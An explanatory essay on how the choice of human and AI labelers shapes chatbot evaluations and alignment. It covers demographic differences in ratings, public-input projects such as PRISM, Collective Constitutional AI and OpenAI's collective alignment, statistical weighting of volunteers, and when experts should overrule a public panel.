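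Judges' views affect a model's test scores even if the judges had no part in training it. Suppose an answer fails a safety test if more than half of a panel call it toxic. If 52% of women would call it toxic, the odds ratio from Ali and colleagues implies that about 47% of men would. The answer would then fail with a large panel of women and pass with a large panel of men. If the shares were 40% of women and 35% of men, it would pass with both. The choice of judges therefore matters most for answers near the cutoff, and a model with many such answers could get quite different results from two panels.

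An evaluator can see how labelers' views change test scores only if the test keeps individual ratings. DICES-350, an early dataset of this kind, contains safety ratings from 104 people for 350 conversations with AI. Each conversation has about 103 ratings, so an evaluator can calculate separate results for women and men or for younger and older people. But a narrower group, such as older Black women, would include only a few of the 104 people.

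A much larger project, HUMAINE, compared how groups of people rank chatbots. It paid 23,404 people in the United States and Britain £9 an hour to judge 28 models (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*). Each person chose a topic and sent the same messages to two unnamed models at once. After at least three exchanges, they picked the better model or called a tie, both overall and on each of four qualities.

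The researchers gave every model an overall score and an adjustment for each group of raters. If η is model A's lead over model B after these adjustments, the chance that A wins is

P(A wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

where a larger ν means more ties. Suppose that A leads by 0.1 overall, but that the adjustments add 0.2 to its lead among younger people and subtract 0.2 among older people. Leaving ties aside, A wins 65% of comparisons judged by younger people and 45% of those judged by older people. The two groups rank the models in opposite orders, and the overall score shows only that A is slightly ahead.

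In the real data, labelers' age affected the models' rankings most. A model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and second among Britons of that age, but fifth among Americans over 55 and tenth among Britons over 55.

These shifts may look larger than they are. Many of the lower-ranked models scored so closely that the researchers could not tell them apart, and a tiny change in score can move one several places. Each group also made only about 1,850 to 2,640 comparisons across 378 possible pairs of models. All three authors work at Prolific, which supplied the participants and would gain if more developers paid for panels like these.

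Despite the differences between groups, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was the clear overall winner, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. It also came first on each of the four qualities, but ranked 13th on HELM, a set of automated tests. For this model, switching from human judges to automated tests made a much bigger difference than switching from one age group to another.

People also had trouble judging some of the qualities that matter most for oversight. On trust, ethics and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% for the overall winner. Most participants had asked for information about subjects such as health, sports or cooking, where a model rarely has a chance to behave unethically. Comparing models on safety requires prompts that could draw out unsafe behavior. A more diverse panel won't help if both models are answering a harmless question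 well.

*Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) found much less variation between groups. People judging how persuasive different models were often disagreed about single items, but political, age and gender groups ranked the models in nearly the same order. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the ranking by people aged 18 to 30 matched the overall ranking at 0.98. The match was weaker for people over 70, at 0.78, but that group was very small. As with Arena's votes, individual disagreements can cancel out in a ranking. The choice of judges may therefore matter little to an evaluator who needs only a ranking, but one who needs to know whether particular answers are acceptable still has to look at single items.

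### When the judge is a model

Even with an AI grader, it still matters whose views the test reflects. In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) compared four small models with people who had labeled offensive comments. They built a profile of each model from the cases where it chose a label that no person had chosen, then ranked the people by how closely they resembled that profile.

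If demographics made no difference, about 25% of every group would be in the closest quarter. When the researchers built the profiles from three other datasets, the figure was about 22% for men aged 18 to 30 from Sub-Saharan Africa and 29% for women aged 30 to 50 from Oceania. The African men were the largest group of labelers in the dataset, with 169 people, so a shortage of them can't explain the result. Lai and colleagues suspect that the models' training text contains too little from the region. If so, hiring more African labelers would not be enough to correct the models.

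The researchers did not test this explanation, and the gap is modest. All four models also produced almost identical figures, which might mean the method reflects the labelers more than the models. When the researchers built the profiles from the same dataset as the labelers, the pattern varied by model, and one model was closer to the young African men than to most other groups.

A developer that lacks Black women among its labelers can't make up for their absence by asking a chatbot to imitate them. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) tested 11 models, each in two versions, by telling them to judge as a member of a particular group. With the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, naming a group moved the judgments closer to those of its real members for every group. With the instruction-trained versions, it moved the judgments closer to those of White people and men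 but further from those of Black people, Asian people and women. The harm was clearest in judgments of offensiveness, and the paper attributes it to stereotyped expectations of the groups.

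## Choosing labelers for questions of value

Gold items can't show whether a labeler is right about how a chatbot should comfort a grieving person or discuss abortion. A developer collecting labels on such questions has to choose whose opinions count, find those people, and decide in advance what it will do if it dislikes their answers.

### Whose views should count

Suppose a user wants a letter that plays on his neighbor John's insecurities, so that John will stop supporting the mayor. OpenAI (2025) uses this example in its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, and wants the model to refuse. The user would probably give a well-written letter a thumbs-up. John would object, but he may never use the chatbot.

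Users are the right people to ask about matters that mostly affect users, such as how long or how friendly an answer should be. Political persuasion also affects people outside the conversation, so a developer should put questions about it to a panel of citizens. The developer can decide matters such as its brand's tone of voice by itself.

A representative panel can still fail the people with the most at stake. If 5% of a population uses a wheelchair, a panel of 1,000 will include about 50 wheelchair users. A percentage based on 50 answers has a margin of error of about 14 points, and the other 950 panelists could outvote the wheelchair users on any question. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) point out in *Collective Constitutional AI* that people who suffer most from a harm are well placed to recognize it. A developer whose chatbot gives advice on accessible travel should therefore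 recruit wheelchair users separately and report their answers separately.

### Four ways to ask the public

Four projects show what a developer or research team can do in practice.

| Project | People | Payment | What they judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | £9 an hour | Answers from 21 models in live conversations | A public dataset |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 people in five countries | $28–90 an hour | Sets of four answers | A public dataset |
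| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 US adults | Through a survey company | Proposed rules for a chatbot | A research model trained on the rules |
| OpenAI's collective alignment | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | No rate in the announcement | Sets of four answers | Changes to the Model Spec |

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited people through Prolific in late 2023. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two on something that mattered to them, and two on something controversial in their community. The work took 70 minutes on average, and wages came to roughly £16,000 before fees. The researchers matched their British and American samples to the census by age, ethnicity and gender, though some skew remained.

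Meta's Community Alignment was larger and paid more. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) describes 233,319 comparisons by people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, two thirds of them in languages other than English. The median person made 67 comparisons. At least ten people compared the same answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how their opinions differ. The full group is not representative, but it includes a subset of 2,215 people balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

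These projects mostly relied on paid participants because payment attracts people who would not volunteer to improve a chatbot. OpenAssistant's volunteers, for example, seem to have been mostly men. But paid participants also select themselves. In PRISM, 84% of participants had already used a language model, directly or inside another product, and the sample was disproportionately White, Western and educated. All participants had to work in English.

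PRISM also provides evidence that the choice of panel matters. Kirk and colleagues simulated panels of 10 to 100 people, let each panel pick its favorite model, and calculated how much everyone else would like that model. Smaller panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. All-male panels tended to pick models that served other people worse. When 100 White Americans chose, the population liked the result more on average than when a representative panel of 100 chose, but people who were not White liked it less. A developer should therefore check each group's satisfaction as well as the average.

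No panel could have pleased everyone. Even the most popular model among Americans was a person's first choice only 45% of the time when it supplied one of up to four answers. That is well above the 25% expected by chance with four answers, but people still preferred another answer more than half the time. Letting users choose a style can help, but it can't settle what a chatbot may do to John, because he and the user want opposite things.

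### Options that people never see

Even a representative panel can only choose among the answers it is shown. Suppose a user writes that she is struggling with a loss. Some people would want the chatbot to mention the support of her faith, and others would want a secular reply. If every answer the panel sees is secular, the labels won't show how many people would have preferred a religious one.

Zhang and colleagues found that this happens often. The survey company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries, separately from the people who made Meta's comparisons. The participants chose among answers that researchers had written or selected to reflect different values, such as tradition or secular reasoning. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. In English,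 nearly all the models' answers leaned toward secular values and individual self-expression, which matched only 41% of people's preferences.

Asking a model for four separate answers produced at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time. Asking it to write four answers together that "represent diverse values" raised this to 60%. In tests, training two Llama models on answers produced the usual way barely moved them toward a chosen value. After training on the more varied answers, the models in most cases expressed that value better than their original versions 70–90% of the time. An AI judge both made the choices and scored the results, so the tests show that varied options make values easier to learn, but they didn't measure whether people liked the new models. Meta used the varied method to collect its human comparisons.

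A developer can apply this cheaply by reading the options before paying anyone to compare them. If a panel is meant to choose between a religious and a secular reply, the options have to include both.

### Voting on rules instead of answers

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked Americans to judge rules for a chatbot rather than its answers. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

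A survey company supplied a sample that matched US adults by age, gender, income and region, but it could not match the sample by race. The researchers screened out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it, because an earlier trial without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed the filter would not bias the sample much. But a survey in March 2023 had found that only 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT, so the filter may have excluded many people whom AI would later affect.

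To choose the rules, the software sorted voters into two groups by opinion. It then scored each statement by multiplying the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. A statement needed a score of about 0.72 to be chosen.

Suppose one group has 900 members and the other has 100. A rule supported by 99% of the large group and 60% of the small group has 95% support overall but scores only 0.59 (0.99 × 0.60), so it fails. A rule with 86% support in both groups scores 0.74 and passes. Like the bridging rule in Community Notes, this scoring protects a minority from being outvoted. It also leaves out the questions that divide people most, so someone else has to answer those.

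Huang and colleagues made other choices that affected the result. They wrote 21 statements to start the voting and removed duplicate and unsuitable proposals, which left 275 statements. They discarded the proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to do so. They set the cutoff so that the public's rules would contain 95 ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, the list of principles it used to train Claude. They describe these choices openly, but another team could reasonably have made different ones.

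Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and another on its own rules. The public-rules model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. On contentious topics, it tended to restate the matter positively where the other model refused. The experiment shows that public input can change a model without making it less capable. It is weaker evidence that the public got the behavior it wanted, because the researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its rules.

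People who choose rules may also be surprised by the answers those rules produce. In PRISM, the qualities people called important in a survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for preferring particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversations, the models or the design of the task may explain this. Whatever the cause, a developer that lets a panel choose rules should also have the panel judge the resulting answers.

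### What OpenAI changed in 2025

In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked people to judge answers and used the results to revise its Model Spec, the rules for how its models should behave. Each participant ranked four answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec. On average, people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret, partly because OpenAI chose the prompts. The model had also been trained on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people even where the Spec was unclear.

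Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposals. After a staff review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One change concerned political content. The earlier Spec already allowed persuasive political content that did not exploit particular people or groups, according to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the project. In the October 2025 Spec, OpenAI added that this applies to any political topic, politician, party or campaign.

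OwnYourAI reports that many participants also wanted political content tailored to the individual, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting. A large share wanted to let consenting adults generate erotica, which OpenAI postponed until it had better safeguards.

An example in the Spec explains the first decision. A 41-year-old father who plans to vote for one candidate asks the model to change his mind. OpenAI wants it to offer general arguments for the other candidate, without tailoring them to him. If it tailored them, anyone could get arguments for manipulating someone by pretending to be that person. A participant who saw only the father's request might reasonably prefer the tailored answer. They would see the danger only if they considered everyone else who could send the same message, and OpenAI acknowledges that its study did not ask participants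 to do that.

OpenAI later published the reasons behind people's choices in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026). Participants rated criteria for answers from −10 to 10 and could add their own. *CoVal* used these ratings to score answers. In a follow-up with 982 people, participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of comparisons, against 50% by chance.

Criteria let a developer see what people disagree about. On universal basic income, participants asked for evidence from real trials, arguments on both sides and serious attention to whether people would work less, none of which a ranking alone would have revealed. But how criteria are combined again affects whose views count. Hitzig and colleagues warn that a shorter version of the dataset, which keeps at most four compatible criteria per prompt, often reflects the dominant views in the group.

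The full version has the opposite weakness. It multiplies each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it, and when a participant added a criterion, only that participant rated it. So one person who adds a criterion and rates it 10 counts as much as 16 people who give another criterion an average of 5, since the fourth root of 16 is 2. OpenAI treats the scores as a diagnostic for models, not as its own position.

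### Correcting a lopsided group of volunteers

A developer that can't afford a paid panel may try to correct the labels it gets from volunteers. Suppose 1,000 volunteers, 850 men and 150 women, judge the same chatbot reply, and 40% of the men and 70% of the women call it harmful. The uncorrected share who call it harmful is 44.5% (0.85 × 40% + 0.15 × 70%), so a majority considers the reply harmless.

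If the population is half men and half women, each group should have equal influence. A weight is a group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Each man's label gets a weight of 0.59 (0.50 / 0.85) and each woman's a weight of 3.33 (0.50 / 0.15). Weighting raises the share who consider the reply harmful to 55%, a majority.

The correction makes the result less precise, because half of it depends on only 150 people. Survey researchers estimate the loss with this formula:

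effective number of labels = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

The effective sample size here is 1,000² / (850 × 0.59² + 150 × 3.33²), or about 510. The developer's 1,000 labels therefore give about the same precision as 510 unweighted ones. The margin of error grows from about 3 points to about 4, so 55% is still clearly a majority. With 100 volunteers in the same proportions, the margin would be about 13 points, and the result could easily be wrong.

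Weighting by more characteristics makes this worse. If only two of the volunteers are women over 65, their two labels might have to represent a tenth of the population. The formula also assumes that each label comes from a different person. If 20 enthusiasts had supplied most of the 1,000 labels, weighting would not make their opinions more typical.

Weights also cannot correct for how volunteers differ from other people of the same sex. Perhaps the women volunteered because they worry about harmful chatbots, and only 50% of women in general would object to the reply. If the male volunteers were typical of men, the true figure would be 45%. The raw result of 44.5% would then be almost exactly right, and weighting would have made it about 10 points worse, which nobody could detect from the volunteers' labels alone.

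The budget would be better spent on recruiting more women. The developer could keep 500 of the men's labels, chosen at random, and pay 350 more women for one label each. At $12 an hour and five minutes per person, their wages would total $350. Comparing the paid women's answers with those of the women who volunteered would also show whether the women volunteers were unusual.

### Asking an AI to stand in for missing people

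Asking an AI model to answer as the missing women would be cheaper still. The evidence on whether this works is mixed, and the most recent is discouraging. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* found that such instructions can move a model's ratings further from the real ratings of women, Black people and Asian people.

The models exaggerated some differences between groups and produced others that human raters did not show. On a 100-point scale, Black raters found comments about 5 points more offensive than the average rater did, but telling an instruction-trained model to answer as a Black person raised its ratings by 8 points. Women rated the comments almost the same as everyone else, yet telling a model to answer as a woman raised its ratings by about 4 points. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, but models gave higher ones when told to answer as an Asian person.

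The harm was also larger than the benefits. When models imitated Black women on offensiveness, the loss was equivalent to moving about 35% of their ratings one step further from the real ones on a five-point scale. When they imitated White men, the average gain over three tasks was equivalent to moving about 4% of ratings one step closer. Larger models matched people better in general but were no better at adopting a group's perspective. Leaving out the instruction to imitate a group also introduces bias, because the models then tended to match White and college-educated raters best.

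Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, are more optimistic about using AI to imitate human raters. They wanted to predict how different people would rate texts, but their datasets had few ratings from some groups. They found that the AI's ratings agreed moderately well with human ratings and might fill some of the gaps. The best way to mix real and artificial ratings depended on the dataset.

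The two papers are compatible, because moderate agreement on average can hide large errors for one group, and Xu and colleagues used imitations to supplement real ratings, not to replace a group. A developer could also supplement real ratings this way after comparing the imitations with at least a few hundred real labels from the group concerned. Base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions, are safer for this, though imitation improved their ratings only slightly on average.

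When the decision is what a chatbot should be allowed to do, using AI to imitate people fails for another reason. In Coyne's terms, a panel has authority because of who its members are, and no one has consented to be represented by a chatbot's guess about them. AI models are more useful for writing varied answers for people to choose from, as they did for Meta and OpenAI.

### Should the public's answer bind the developer?

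The argument for making public input binding starts from the fact that a small number of developers set the values of widely used models, and the public has little opportunity to influence them, as Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* acknowledges. The Collective Intelligence Project's *CIP and Anthropic launch Collective Constitutional AI* calls public input crucial because these models will shape how people work and communicate. People who disagree about values may still accept a decision if the procedure was fair. That is harder when the company can discard the result, because outsiders can't easily tell whether it rejected a proposal for being dangerous or for being inconvenient.

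There are also good arguments against it. About 1,000 people from 19 countries have no mandate from everyone else, and a different 1,000 might decide differently. They bear no responsibility if their choice injures someone. Kirk and colleagues add that people's preferences can conflict with the interests of others or with their own, for instance when they want a chatbot to seem human despite evidence that this can harm them. OpenAI did not ask its participants whether they approved of the final proposals, so even a promise to adopt the proposals would not have guaranteed that participants got what they wanted.

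So far, developers have treated public input as advice. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to keep humanity in control of AI's behavior, but the company makes changes only after internal review. It is also less willing to accept public proposals that affect its highest-level rules. It has published the participants' answers, so critics can check whether its conclusions follow from them.

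The objections to binding votes are strongest for broad, dangerous questions and weak for narrow ones. A developer could agree to follow a panel's vote on a narrow question, such as whether a chatbot should mention religion to a grieving user who has not brought it up. It would publish the options, the panel's composition and the voting rule in advance, then train the model on whichever option wins. Before the vote, it should remove any option it would refuse to release. On all other questions, it should call the panel advisory and publish its reasons whenever it departs from the panel's view.

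### When experts should overrule a panel

OpenAI's plan for erotica shows how public and expert judgment can conflict. In October 2025 the company said it would allow erotica for adults, and *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that its chief executive defended the decision against critics. That month, OpenAI's *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025) introduced a group of outside specialists who would advise the company but not make its decisions.

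In January 2026 the advisers unanimously opposed the plan, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. They argued that erotica from a chatbot could make users emotionally dependent and that minors would get around the age checks. In March OpenAI shelved the plan indefinitely after staff, investors and advisers objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which cites a Financial Times report. Because all three groups objected, it is unclear how much the advisers' opinion mattered.

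There was good reason to give the advisers' view more weight than the survey. Whether a chatbot makes people dependent and how many minors would get past an age check are questions of fact, and specialists can know more about them than a panel does. OpenAI's participants judged erotica without being asked to consider children's safety or emotional reliance, so their support shows that many people like the idea in itself but doesn't show whether they accept its risks.

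Experts should be able to stop a popular change immediately when the possible harm is severe or hard to reverse. For example, no panel's vote should lead a chatbot to give instructions for making a biological weapon. For less extreme risks, the developer can show the experts' evidence to a new panel and ask again. The developer might explain that an age check lets 5% of minors through, and ask whether adults' freedom is worth that risk.

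If the informed panel still says yes, any remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable, and a psychologist's training gives her no special right to decide that. The company could refuse because of the law, its reputation or its investors, but it should give that reason instead of citing its experts.
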